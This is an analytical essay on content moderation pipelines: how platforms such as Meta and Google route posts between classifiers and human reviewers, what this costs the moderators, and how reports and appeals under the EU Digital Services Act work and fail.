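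This allowed Meta to respond quickly to new kinds of abuse. After the 2021 European football championship final, users posted racist comments about Black players with emojis that are harmless in other contexts. Engineers wrote a simple rule that looked for those emojis in discussions of football. The system could then adjust the rule's weight based on reviewers' verdicts, and reduce it once the trend had passed.

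To decide which post reviewers should see first, the system estimates a quantity Meta calls integrity value:

integrity value = (predicted future views + a constant) × severity

The constant keeps a severe post from dropping to the bottom of the queue just because few people are likely to see it. Reviewers first get the posts whose integrity value is changing fastest, so a post that is about to spread can move ahead of one that has already had most of its views.

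Meta compared this system with the general model in August 2021, in a trial that covered over two million review jobs. With the same review capacity, this system achieved 13 percent more integrity value. To match it, the general model would have needed about 780,000 more hours of review a year, or roughly 390 full-time reviewers.

This is some of the best evidence for the routing view because it comes from a controlled trial on a real platform, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 25.2 percent, so the true gain could be very small. The trial also replaced one general model with many specialised ones, so part of the gain may come from better detection. Integrity value depends on Meta's own severity weights and predictions of future views, and the trial did not measure how much harmful content users saw.

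### When the queue is too long

Lykouris and Weng argue that Facebook's published methods still relied too heavily on fixed thresholds. A fixed range of scores will send reviewers too many posts during an election and too few on a slow night. They built a mathematical model of a pipeline in which the numbers of new posts and reviewers both vary.

In this model, the system makes three decisions. When a post arrives, the system provisionally keeps or removes it and decides whether to add it to the review queue. When a reviewer becomes free, the system chooses which waiting post to assign. The reviewer can reverse the initial decision to keep or remove the post.

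Each post does some harm or good in every period it stays up. Reviewers can determine how much exactly, but the classifier can only estimate it from posts of the same type. The system keeps a post if the expected harm of keeping it is smaller than the expected good lost by removing it. If every violation does harm M and every harmless post does good W, this is again the rule that the system removes a post when p > W/(W + M).

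The model also implies that the borderline posts companies tend to send to reviewers are not always the most valuable to check. Suppose a joke is equally likely to do one unit of good or one unit of harm. Reviewing it gains half a unit on average. Now suppose a health tip has a 90% chance of doing five units of good and a 10% chance of doing 20 units of harm. Without a review, the service should keep the tip, because its expected good is 4.5 units and its expected harm is 2. But a review would prevent those 2 units of harm, which is four times the gain from reviewing the joke, even though the joke is the closer call.

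The queue matters too. Lykouris and Weng propose sending a post to review if

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

Here r is the expected loss per period from leaving the initial decision unchecked, ℓ is the number of periods in which people will view the post, and Q is the number of similar posts already waiting. The constant β determines how long the queue may become. The system sends even fairly clear cases to reviewers when few posts are waiting, but as the queue grows, it sends only those where a mistake would cause a large loss. The next free reviewer gets the oldest post from the queue that is longest after adjusting for how quickly reviewers can judge each type of post.

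A fixed threshold can fail even in a simple case. One post arrives every minute, the classifier gives every post the same score, and the only reviewer needs two minutes for each. A fixed threshold must send the reviewer either all of these posts or none. Sending none leaves the reviewer idle, while sending all makes the queue grow by 30 posts an hour, so the reviewer is soon judging posts that nobody reads any more. Sending about half would avoid both problems.

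Lykouris and Weng measured each policy by its regret, the loss beyond that of an idealised system with the same review capacity. If humans review no posts or every post, regret can grow in proportion to how long posts attract views. With their rule, it grows at most with the square root of that time, so the limit on regret doubles when posts attract views for four times as long. In a simulation where the number of reviewers regularly fell from nine to two, their rule stayed close to the ideal. Five other policies did much worse, including one that allowed for changes in staffing but ignored the actual length of the queue.

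Routing also affects what the classifier can learn. In another of their examples, half of the text posts and 95 percent of the videos are harmful. The texts arrive first and fill the queue. Because the queue of texts is always longer, reviewers almost certainly never see a video. With no verdicts on videos, the system keeps estimating their average harm at zero and leaves them all up. The solution is to reserve one place in the queue for a type of post the system has too little data on, and have reviewers judge that post first.

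These results assume that reviewers never make mistakes, that the system has accurate data on how long each post will attract views, and that a post does the same amount of harm in every period. They are a guide to using reviewers well, but not a prediction of how much harm a real platform would avoid.

Later work also considers classifiers that get worse. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, consider a system that sends a case to a reviewer when the expected cost of an automatic mistake exceeds the cost of the review plus the cost of delaying everyone else in the queue. A growing backlog raises the cost of delay, so the system should send fewer cases. If the classifier becomes less reliable, it should usually send more. These effects conflict when a new kind of abuse appears, because the service then needs its reviewers most and has the least time to spare. Montanari, Scarsini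 and Perchet (2026), in *Learning When to Automate*, study a similar choice for a chatbot that can pass tasks to a human agent.

Wang and Rachev also prove that there is a point beyond which no threshold works. Up to that point, better routing can make up for a shortage of reviewers. Suppose a service's safety standard requires people to review an average of 12,000 posts a day, but its reviewers can handle only 10,000. The backlog will grow by an average of 2,000 posts a day unless the service breaks its standard. The researchers suggest hiring more reviewers or accepting fewer posts. A better classifier would also help, because it would leave fewer posts in doubt.

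### Limits of a threshold

Defenders of the classifier point out that moving a threshold only trades one kind of mistake for the other, along a curve that the classifier determines. In the example of a million posts, 900 violations remain among the 979,000 posts with the lowest scores, even after the service doubles its reviewers. To remove those 900 automatically, the service would have to remove almost every other post.

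A classifier can make many mistakes even among the posts it scores highest. Of the 0.5 percent of tweets that Tonneau and colleagues' detector scored as most hateful, an average of 38 percent across languages were rude or aggressive but did not attack a protected group. Raising the threshold removes few of these mistakes if the classifier gives insults and hate speech similar scores. If the service sends these tweets to human reviewers instead, the reviewers spend much of their time on ordinary rudeness.

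Someone also has to choose W and M. For low-stakes decisions this may be fairly easy. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026) used a model to predict whether human reviewers would reject edits to posts on the programming site. It recommends a threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 for sending edits to immediate review, to balance the reviewers' workload against the number of bad edits they see. Another user can correct a bad edit that gets through, but there is no comparable remedy once a stalker has someone's home address.

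The two kinds of error also harm different people. A wrongful ban mostly harms the shop owner who is banned, while a missed threat mostly harms its target. The company may lose little from either. Wang and Rachev measure every cost in money, including legal liability, reviewers' pay and lost customers. A threshold that is optimal for the company by this measure could still allow a great deal of harm to users if that harm costs the company nothing.

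More sophisticated methods also leave this choice to people. The system in *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly measures conditions on a platform, such as the amount of harmful content and the level of user activity, compares them with target values, and chooses the mix of warnings, removals and bans that should bring the platform closest to the targets. In simulations it recovered better from sudden surges of harmful content than the other strategies tested, and it used severe penalties more selectively. But someone has to set a target for each condition and a weight for each target. A person who cares more about user activity than about harm could set the weights accordingly, and the system would optimize for those priorities just as efficiently.

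The order of review involves a similar choice. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) asked Reddit moderators how they work through their review queue. Several started with posts that the automatic filter had caught, often to restore any it had removed by mistake. Another put users' reports first because "humans are always a priority over machines". Moderators who start with filtered posts reverse wrongful removals sooner, while those who start with reports are quicker to reach violations the filter missed.

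Defenders of the routing view can accept that people must decide how much each kind of error matters and still point out that bad routing is wasteful whatever they decide. In the example of a million posts, the service caught 1,710 violations when reviewers saw the highest-scoring posts and 919 when they saw random ones. Reviewers also see fewer harmless posts under the better routing, so if they wrongly remove one percent of those, they make about 91 wrongful removals instead of 100. Because the better routing reduces both kinds of error, no choice of W and M would make the random order preferable.

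## The view that safety lies in human reviewers

In their model of the review queue, Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers never make mistakes. Moderators and the researchers who study their work make the more modest claim that a person can often work out what a post means when software cannot, and that the rest of the pipeline would get worse without a steady supply of these judgments.

### What a person can add

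In May 2023, during a political crisis in Pakistan, a politician called in parliament for public officials, including himself, to be hanged. A news outlet posted the speech on Facebook, where Meta's software flagged it 45 times as possible incitement to violence. Someone who knows that the speaker included himself and that the outlet was reporting the news has good reason to leave the video up, but the first two reviewers reached opposite decisions. Policy specialists then decided that the video broke no rule, and the Oversight Board agreed with them.

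Context can matter even for child abuse images, where the case for acting without a reviewer looked strongest. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, cites a Facebook study of 150 accounts that the company had reported to the authorities. Three quarters of them had sent the images without malicious intent, for example out of outrage or as a bad joke. Intent matters in deciding what should happen to the sender, though it does not make the images acceptable. EFF also describes 75 accounts that LinkedIn reported to European authorities in late 2021 because their files matched known abuse material. When people checked, they confirmed only 31. These samples are small, but they are a reason not to treat Meta's low rate of reversals after appeals as its true error rate.

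People also decide which cases are urgent. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 29.3 million reports in 2021, mostly of images it had seen before. Its 40 analysts concentrate on new images, which may show a child nobody has found yet. That year the organisation alerted the authorities to more than 4,260 potential new victims, according to the New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022).

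Moderators who defend the value of their work may not want to do all of it. For *Beyond Content Exposure*, Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 people who had moderated for Meta or TikTok in Africa. One said that some posts "should not be handled by human beings at all". Another doubted that companies could rely completely on AI, and wanted a few reviewers, given longer breaks, to check the most dangerous material.

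### Reviewers as a source of labels

Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024) explain in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* that Google uses human reviewers' ratings to train and test its classifiers, as well as to handle user reports and appeals. A classifier's measured accuracy is therefore largely its rate of agreement with reviewers, so a classifier that has learned their mistakes can be scored as correct when it repeats them.

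To check the labels, the Google researchers reviewed 500 English comments, 100 from each of five groups. In each group that raters had marked as violations, the researchers disagreed with at most 2 percent of the labels. They thought 8 percent of the comments marked harmless broke a rule, and they could not judge another 15 percent without the surrounding conversation, which the raters had seen. If the researchers were right about the 8 percent, even a perfect model could appear to have a precision of only about 92 percent, because the test would count some of its correct flags as mistakes. But the researchers were not trained raters, so they may have misjudged some comments.

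They also tested how much a wrong label affects a language model's accuracy. For each comment, they gave Google's PaLM 2 five similar comments with the raters' labels. Reversing one of the five labels lowered accuracy by between two and five percentage points, depending on the policy. For election misinformation, accuracy fell from 98.2 to 94.0 percent. PaLM 2 is several generations old, and newer models may be less affected by a wrong label.

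This argument supports having skilled reviewers, but not necessarily thousands of them. Thomas and colleagues estimate that a language model needs only tens or hundreds of labelled examples in its prompts, or thousands if engineers retrain it. A small team of experts could supply these. The team would still need to know each language the service covers, and someone would have to find new kinds of abuse for the team to label.

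### What a pipeline stops learning

The choice of posts to review affects what the next classifier can learn. Thomas and colleagues tested a language model on a queue of user reports, about 90 percent of which were wrong. They estimated that the model could remove 41.5 percent of the queue while still sending reviewers 95.1 percent of the violations. That would save reviewers a lot of work, but about one violation in twenty would go unreviewed.

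The researchers could estimate this loss because people and the model both judged all 2,700 items in the trial. Once such a filter is in use, reviewers see only what it passes on, and the company can no longer calculate how much it misses. The company most needs the missed posts for training, because the model was confidently wrong about them. If engineers treat the dismissed posts as harmless when they train the next model, it will learn the same mistake.

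Suppose pupils start using an ordinary word as an insult, and the classifier gives their posts a score of 0.1. A service that reviews only posts above 0.5 will not discover the new meaning unless someone reports it, and a filter like Google's might then dismiss the report. If nobody checks automatic removals, the service will also keep removing a harmless phrase that the classifier mistakes for abuse, and will record each removal as a success.

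A random sample would reveal both problems, but finding missed violations this way takes a lot of work. In the earlier example of a million posts, reviewers would have to read nearly 1,100 of the lowest-scoring posts to find one violation. If they set aside a tenth of their 10,000-post capacity for this, they would find about one. Over many months, such samples would help estimate the total, but they would be too slow to catch a new insult while it spreads. A reviewer who belongs to the community and recognises the word could catch it much sooner, provided a post containing it reaches the queue.

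### What the work does to reviewers

Much of the research on moderators concerns their health and treatment. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* cites Sarah T. Roberts's finding, from interviews with commercial moderators, that factory-like routines had burned many of them out. *When Testing AI Tests Us* draws on Roberts's research, among other work, to describe how contract moderators often lacked adequate health benefits and how some avoided counselling because they did not want to revisit what they had seen. Outside companies employ tens of thousands of moderators, according to a 2020 report by Paul Barrett that Abdelkadir and colleagues cite.

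Two recent surveys measured moderators' psychological distress with the CORE-10, a ten-question questionnaire. Abdelkadir and colleagues surveyed 134 current and former moderators from 12 African countries. The moderators' average score was 21.9, compared with about 9.9 in the general population, and 55 percent had moderate-to-severe or severe distress. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, received answers from 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company. These moderators averaged 10.7, and 24.4 percent scored in the moderate-to-severe range. An earlier anonymous survey had found 34.6 percent in that range.

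The gap between the two averages does not measure how much worse African working conditions are. About two thirds of the African moderators reported seeing distressing content several times a day, whereas fewer than a third of those at the company in Spence and DeMarco's study saw it daily. Abdelkadir and colleagues also recruited through online groups of moderators, which may have attracted people with more to complain about, and all their Meta respondents had left the job. Former TikTok moderators averaged 21.1 and current ones 17.2. The interviews suggest that the harm may last or even grow after people leave, but the most distressed moderators may also be the most likely to quit.

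The evidence that the content itself does harm is firmer. At the one company Spence and DeMarco studied, moderators who saw distressing material every day scored about 4.5 points higher than those who saw it weekly or monthly, after the researchers adjusted for sex, age, location and time in the job. But moderators who are already distressed may find more of what they see upsetting.

Targets and insecure pay add to the strain. Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling* summarises a report by the labour rights organisation Equidem, in which workers in Colombia and Kenya described having 7 to 12 seconds per case and 700 to 1,000 cases per shift. Bonuses could make up 70 percent of their pay. An eight-hour shift with 1,000 cases allows about 29 seconds per case, so the limit of 7 to 12 seconds probably did not apply to the whole shift. According to Brookings'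 *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, Equidem surveyed 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya, who reported 60 incidents of psychological harm.

In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026), moderators in Kenya say that software scores their speed, accuracy and idle time, and that these scores affect their bonuses and contracts. *Engineered precarities* (2026), by the German development agency GIZ, includes similar accounts of close monitoring and low tolerance for mistakes. Lawsuits have not necessarily improved conditions. According to the investigative newsroom TBIJ (2025), Meta ended its contract with Sama in Kenya after moderators' work there led to legal action, and secretly moved the work to another firm, Teleperformance, in Ghana.

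### Whether working conditions change decisions

Harm to workers is a reason to improve their jobs even if it doesn't affect users. To show that it also makes moderation worse, researchers would need to compare reviewers' decisions under different conditions, which the surveys of distress did not do. A tired reviewer may make more mistakes, or may stay just as accurate but suffer more to do so.

The clearest evidence of an effect on decisions concerns language. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2024) found that moderators had to judge posts from across the Arab world, including posts in North African dialects they often did not understand, which led to inaccurate and inconsistent decisions. The research was part of a project on four languages that used interviews, discussion groups and a survey of more than 560 social media users, according to the Social Science Research Council.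 Although these methods can reveal a problem, they cannot measure how many extra mistakes it causes.

Other evidence comes from individual accounts. One moderator told Abdelkadir and colleagues that a tool that greys out disturbing parts of images made it easy to miss violations. An article carried by Today in the Markets describes moderators in Kenya who learned to watch the first and last 15 seconds of a video and scroll quickly through the rest. A reviewer doing this could easily miss a brief threat in the middle. A moderator from Ethiopia's Tigray region told AlgorithmWatch that ambiguous posts about the war there made it harder to meet speed and accuracy targets and so reduced reviewers' bonuses.

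Automation could make an existing time target harder to meet. Suppose half of a reviewer's posts take 8 seconds each and the other half take 28, for an average of 18. If a model takes over the easy half, the remaining posts take 28 seconds each, and a reviewer who must still finish one every 18 seconds will have to rush. Researchers could test the effect of rushing by giving reviewers the same posts with randomly assigned time limits and counting their errors, but the labour studies rely on interviews and questionnaires.

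### How accurate reviewers are

Professional moderators are hard to recruit for experiments, so many studies use crowdworkers instead. But for *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) recruited 25 experienced moderators from Snapchat. Each moderator judged 2,400 English posts: 800 with no explanation, 800 with the general rule that the post supposedly broke, and 800 with the relevant words highlighted and labelled, for example as the target of an insult or a dehumanising comparison. The researchers varied the order and rotated the posts between conditions.

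Without explanations, moderators' accuracy ranged from 73 to 92 percent. That is a wide range for people doing the same job, but the researchers had to score them against crowdworkers' labels, so the moderators could have been right in some of the cases counted as mistakes. Their average time per post also varied, from under 7 seconds for the fastest moderator to 45 for the slowest.

Highlighting the relevant words saved an average of 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4 percent of the usual 18.14 seconds, with no significant change in accuracy. If the same saving applied to the two million items a day that Meta's reviewers handled in late 2021, it would free about 740 hours a day. The general explanations saved no time, and most moderators looked at them only when in doubt. However, the highlights came from a carefully edited dataset, and the best model then available for producing such explanations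 was much less accurate.

Thomas and colleagues compared their language model's verdicts with those of Google's raters and found that 7.4 percent of 80,000 differed. The researchers examined 100 disagreements for each of four policies and decided whether the model or the raters were right.

| Policy | Model right | Rater right | Too little context to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 49% | 43% | 8% |
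| Harassment | 43% | 47% | 10% |
| Election misinformation | 43% | 52% | 5% |
| Violent extremism | 34% | 50% | 16% |

The model recognised "88" in one comment as a Nazi code, which a rater may have overlooked, but it missed a likely slur disguised as the word "knickers". Because people and the model made different mistakes, the researchers suggest sending disagreements to additional reviewers. Checking only disagreements cannot catch mistakes that the rater and the model both make.

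### Deference to machine suggestions

A reviewer who sees the software's verdict first may simply agree with it. Calabrese and colleagues cite an experiment in which wrong explanations persuaded crowdworkers to change their minds about whether a post was hateful. They also cite evidence that people without professional training often change their opinions of a post over time even without new information, so the explanations may not account for every change.

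The Snapchat moderators seemed harder to mislead. A tenth of the posts they reviewed broke no rule but came with explanations that treated them as violations, and the moderators' accuracy on harmless posts did not change significantly. Another tenth broke a rule but came with the wrong reason, which is a weaker test of deference because a moderator who trusted the reason would still reach the right verdict. The moderators also knew they were in an experiment and had instructions to judge the post, not the explanation.

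Suggestions can also make reviewers more accurate. In a second Google trial, a language model highlighted keywords for reviewers. Over two weeks, their recall was 9 percentage points higher and their precision 11 points higher than in the previous two weeks. The reviewers had chosen to use the feature and the trial had no separate control group, so other changes between the two periods could explain part of the gain. Thomas and colleagues warn that such help could bias reviewers towards the model's output, but they do not report how reviewers performed when the highlighted words were misleading.

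Pay can also encourage reviewers to defer to the software. A worker at an outsourcing firm in Nairobi told AlgorithmWatch that disagreeing with the automated quality checks could affect bonuses, shifts and job security. If reviewers lose money by contradicting the software, their agreement with it is not good evidence that it is right.

### The photographs that Google reported

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco whom the New York Times calls Mark photographed his toddler's swollen genitals to track the problem. His wife then called a nurse, who asked for pictures for a doctor to examine before a video appointment. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the infection soon cleared up. Mark's phone had copied the photographs to Google's servers, where a classifier designed to detect previously unseen abuse images flagged them.

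Google's process required a person to confirm that the photographs met the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. Google had consulted paediatricians so that its staff would recognise medical conditions, but its head of child safety said the reviewers saw no rash or redness. Google disabled Mark's account and made the required report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. A search of the account also found an older video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark did not remember the video but thought it was probably an innocent family moment.

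The police obtained the contents of Mark's account and concluded that no crime had occurred, but Google refused to restore the account even after Mark sent it the police report. The same thing happened to a father in Houston one day after Mark's troubles began. He had taken pictures at a paediatrician's request, and a detective cleared him after seeing his messages with the paediatrician. The centre counted both children among its potential new victims for 2021.

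EFF blames both the software and the employees who checked it. The case illustrates correlated failure, in which a second check tends to fail on the same cases as the first. The chance that both make a mistake is

P(both wrong) = P(software wrong) × P(reviewer wrong, given that the software is wrong)

Suppose the software wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless family photographs, and reviewers would wrongly condemn 1 percent if they saw them all. If the errors are independent, both checks will fail on 100 harmless photographs in a million. But a close-up taken for a doctor may look like abuse to both the software and the reviewers. If reviewers wrongly condemn 30 percent of the harmless photographs that the software flags, both checks will fail on 3,000 in a million. The reviewers' overall error rate can still be 1 percent, so a test on ordinary photographs would not reveal the problem.

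Google's reviewers may have deferred too much to the software, in which case hiding its verdict might have helped. Or they may have shared its blind spot and would have been misled by the photographs alone, in which case they needed information from outside the image, such as the nurse's request. It is unclear from the published account which happened, though the reporter, who saw the photographs, thought the decision to flag them was understandable.

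Software and people can also make the same mistakes about text. When users of a neighbourhood social network described being the target of racism, five widely used moderation algorithms flagged their posts disproportionately often, and so did other users. The users who flagged the posts were not professional reviewers, but their mistakes show that adding a human check does not necessarily correct the software's bias. Reframing the guidelines reduced the problem among people across the political spectrum. Lee (2023), a doctoral thesis on this kind of discrimination, also proposes an intervention based on empathy.

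A mistake that gets past both checks may affect later decisions. Google trained its classifier partly on potentially illegal images it had previously found in users' accounts, and says it may keep reported images, without the account details, to improve detection. A medical photograph that a reviewer wrongly confirmed could therefore become a training example of abuse and make the classifier more likely to flag similar photographs.

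In December 2022, Google announced that users could provide more context when appealing such bans (Hill, 2022, *Google changes its appeals process for accounts flagged as containing CSAM*). Mark had already explained the infection in his first appeal, which Google rejected within days without giving a reason.

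## The view that safety lies in reports, appeals and outside review

The person who posted a picture, or the person in it, often knows something that no classifier or reviewer could learn from the picture alone, as Mark knew about his child's infection. Reports and appeals bring this knowledge into the pipeline.

Mistakes are also certain at this scale. A service that judged two billion posts a day and got 99.9 percent right would still make two million mistakes. The Oversight Board, groups that represent users and the drafters of the EU's Digital Services Act therefore put much of their effort into finding and reversing mistakes. The Act depends on users to start this process, because a platform generally becomes liable for illegal content only if it fails to act after learning about it, often from a user's report.

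The proactive rate covers only content that the platform acted on, so a high rate does not mean that user reports are unimportant. If users report a thousand hateful posts and the company leaves them all up, the rate does not change.

### What the Act requires

Suppose a user in Slovakia sees a comment that calls for violence against Roma people. Under Article 16, the platform must give her an easy way to report illegal content. It must confirm that it received her report and decide promptly. It must then tell her the result, whether software made the decision, and how she can challenge it.

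If a platform leaves up a reported comment, Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets the person who reported it complain to the platform. The comment's author has the same right if the platform removes it. The platform must not use software alone to decide the complaint, although the Act does not specify how closely a person must review it.

Article 21 lets either of them go on to an independent settlement body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or 180 in exceptional cases. The platform must engage with it in good faith but does not have to follow its decision.

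*Rights without reach*, by HateAid, a German organisation that supports people facing online abuse, describes how easily users can miss these protections. The duties in Article 16 apply to reports of illegal content, but platforms have a separate channel for reports that a post breaks their own rules. On Facebook, reporting a threat as a breach of the rules took five clicks, while reporting it as illegal took at least 15. Many users probably choose the shorter path without knowing that it gives them fewer rights.

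### A test of the complaint systems

Between April 2024 and July 2025, HateAid reported 301 posts and comments to Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. Its lawyers had judged each one very likely to be illegal. The platforms removed 44 percent after a simple report in 2024 and 47 percent in 2025. HateAid also filed 134 complaints about refusals to remove content, and their success rate fell from 24 percent in 2024 to 7.2 percent in 2025. After all the reports, complaints and outside rulings, 57 percent of the material was gone.

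Meta's complaint system became much faster in the same period. In 2024, half of Facebook's responses to complaints took more than a week. In 2025, it answered 94 percent of complaints within three days, but it rejected nearly all of them. Meta had loosened its rules on hateful content in January 2025, although this did not change which posts were illegal.

YouTube offered no way to complain about its decisions on reported comments. In 2024, TikTok answered 76 percent of complaints in exactly 30 minutes, which HateAid takes as a sign that software decided them. But a system that sends out human decisions in batches could produce the same pattern, so the timing alone does not prove a breach of Article 20.

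HateAid chose the material by hand and says the results are not representative. Another organisation with different material can get very different results. Point de Contact, a French association, is a trusted flagger, so platforms must give its reports priority. According to INHOPE's *Point de Contact Publishes 2025 Transparency Report* (2026), platforms and hosting services removed 97 percent of the content it reported as illegal, but only 64 percent of the intimate images shared without consent.

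### Rulings with and without the evidence

The largest set of outside rulings comes from Appeals Centre Europe, a settlement body in Dublin that judges whether platforms followed their own rules. From April 2025 to March 2026, it received more than 24,000 disputes, of which 12,400 were eligible (*Transparency Report*, 2026).

For its best-known result, the centre examined 1,433 posts that platforms had left up after someone reported them as hate speech. It disagreed with the platform in 70 percent of cases. The rate was 83 percent for TikTok, 74 percent for Instagram, 61 percent for Facebook and 58 percent for YouTube.

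The centre had seen the post in these cases, but in most of its other decisions the platform never sent it the content. If the platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the centre may rule for the user by default, without judging who was right.

| Type of dispute | Decisions after seeing the content | Share of these against the platform | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content left up | Over 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
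| Content removed | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Account suspended | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% | 7,378 |

Counting the default decisions with the others would give users a success rate of 88 percent, but most of those successes would be due to missing files. The centre's first transparency report, covering November 2024 to August 2025, combined both kinds of decision in its headline figure of over 75 percent. YouTube sent no content in that period, so the centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about it, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*.

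Banned users fare worst. Meta sent the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. The centre's chief executive, Thomas Hughes, said platforms often blame "operational limitations" (Courthouse News' *Big Tech's moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe's appeals system*). When the platform doesn't send the content, the user wins a default decision but usually doesn't get the account back.

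Platforms may leave a post up even after a ruling based on the evidence. Three campaign groups, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than 1,000 disputes about content left up in which Appeals Centre Europe saw the post. The centre ruled against the platform in 68 percent of them, or roughly 700 cases, but knows of only a handful in which the platform then removed the post. In the rest, platforms either rejected the decision or did not reply, so they may have removed a few more posts without telling anyone.

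Some platforms do comply. Meta restored a Czech photographer's nude picture about three months after the dispute began. HateAid took 50 cases to four settlement bodies and had received 25 decisions by August 2025. Twenty confirmed that the content was illegal, and about two thirds of those led to removal. Platforms may take a finding of illegality more seriously than an outsider's reading of their own rules, but 20 decisions are too few to be sure.

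### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

It would be wrong to conclude that TikTok misjudges 83 percent of reported hate speech. An overturn rate covers only the decisions that someone chose to challenge. Let e be the share of a platform's decisions that are wrong, a the chance that someone challenges a wrong decision, and b the chance that someone challenges a correct one. If the appeal body always judges correctly, then

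overturn rate = ea / (ea + (1 − e)b)

Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts and 5,000 of the removals are wrong. If 10 percent of the wrongly treated users appeal, and 0.5 percent of the others do, the appeal body gets 500 valid appeals and 475 invalid ones. If it decides them all correctly, it overturns 51 percent, although the error rate is 5 percent. A platform with four times as many wrong removals would have the same overturn rate if 10 percent of its wrongly treated users and 2.4 percent of the others appealed, so nobody could tell from the overturn rate alone which platform made more errors.

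Few people appeal. In 2024, users appealed about 5 percent of Meta's actions against known child abuse material in private messages, though that category is not typical. Some innocent users may have been too ashamed or frightened to appeal.

The campaign groups especially affect the figures for hate speech. They submitted nearly half of all the content the centre examined that platforms had left up, and they chose cases they expected to win. Their success rates ranged from 64 percent for the Polish group to 84 percent for the Slovak one. TikTok's rate could therefore be higher than YouTube's because TikTok moderates worse, or because people brought stronger cases against it.

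Platforms can also influence the result by choosing which removed posts to send to the centre. A company that withheld its most embarrassing removals would lose fewer of the cases decided on the evidence. Platforms have less influence when the content is still online, because the centre can follow the user's link to it.

In its rulings, the centre found that about 1,000 reported posts broke the platforms' own rules on hate speech. The rulings also help show where moderation failed. The Slovak group digiQ mostly sent posts in Slovak that automated filters had missed or the platforms had never assessed. Hughes blames many of the mistakes on weak review of context, too little language expertise, and users who replace letters with symbols to evade filters. Better detectors or reviewers could prevent such mistakes before anyone needs to appeal.

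### Repair after the harm

Appeals work better for wrongful removals than for harmful posts that the system missed. A user whose post is removed usually receives a notice and has a reason to object. A successful appeal can restore photographs, contacts and followers, but a shop owner will not recover the sales lost in the meantime.

A harmful post does most of its damage early. Suppose the number of views a post gets halves every day. Removing it t days after it appears then prevents a share of its total views equal to

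2^(−t)

Removing a post after one day prevents half of its views, after three days an eighth, and after a week less than one percent. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average. Late removal is more useful if the post keeps resurfacing, or if it contains something like a home address that remains dangerous however few people see it.

The person harmed may also never see the post, for instance because classmates shared it in a closed group. In September 2025, someone posted an apparently AI-generated video on Instagram that showed a woman's underwear. Meta's software identified it the next day as potentially harmful and likely to spread, but nobody reviewed it, according to the Oversight Board's decision. Two users then reported the video and one appealed, but neither got a review. Experts told the Board that victims benefit most from fast removal and from detection that does not depend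 on their own reports (Oversight Board's *Non-Public Figures Need More Protection Over Sexualized Deepfakes*). The Board wants Meta to let friends and family report such material on a victim's behalf, which would help only if someone at Meta reviewed the reports.

### The Scottish councillor's video

In November 2025, a Facebook user posted a realistic video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland seemed to excuse rape by refugees. She had never said the words. The video was in an album with a photograph of her and other women at a protest against the far right. The album and video together got more than 5,000 views.

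The councillor and another user reported the video as bullying, but Meta's systems did not prioritise it for human review, according to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026). Both appealed, and again no person reviewed it. The other user then appealed to the Board, which takes only a small selection of cases. It announced this case in May 2026. On 17 September, ten months after the video appeared, the Board ordered Meta to remove it.

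Poor routing explains why nobody reviewed the video, but a review might not have led to its removal. When the Board selected the case, Meta's experts examined it and decided the video broke no rule. Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) gives the reasons. The company does not protect adult public figures from unwanted manipulated images, it read the remark as being about some refugees, not all, and it thought the video was meant to be funny. An ordinary reviewer applying the same rules would probably have left it up too.

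A majority of the Board found that the video accused refugees as a group of sexual crimes and so counted as hate speech. A minority thought that it targeted the politician's supposed opinions, and that political speech deserved more protection. The Board agreed with Meta that the bullying rules did not require removal. The councillor had reported the video as an attack on herself, but it was removed because of what it said about refugees.

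A user who knows employees at a platform can sometimes bypass the report queue, even if their report contains the same facts as any other user's would. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), decided in June, concerns an Instagram account with over 70,000 followers that had posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. According to the decision, Meta reviewed these threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew.

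### Appeals that software decides

An appeal can correct a mistake if the second judge knows something new or tends to make different mistakes from the first. If the same kind of model reads the same post, it will often repeat the error, just as Google's reviewers agreed with the classifier about Mark's photographs.

In March 2026, Camille Hanson learned that Meta had marked her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception. She and her husband used the accounts to run an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. She appealed, and a week later Meta refused and told her she could not ask again. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells her case from a New York Times report published in July. By then, more than 60,000 people had signed a petition asking for explanations of bans and human review of appeals.

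The Hansons work from Portugal, so the Act covers them. If software alone rejected the appeal, as the report suggests, Meta broke Article 20. Meta had said in March that people still made the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, and it is unclear how that fits with her experience. A person may have approved the software's decision without checking it.

Meta told the Times in response that its newer AI systems have a lower error rate and that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. Neither point shows how well appeals work, because a company could halve its wrongful bans and still offer no remedy to the users it still wrongly bans.

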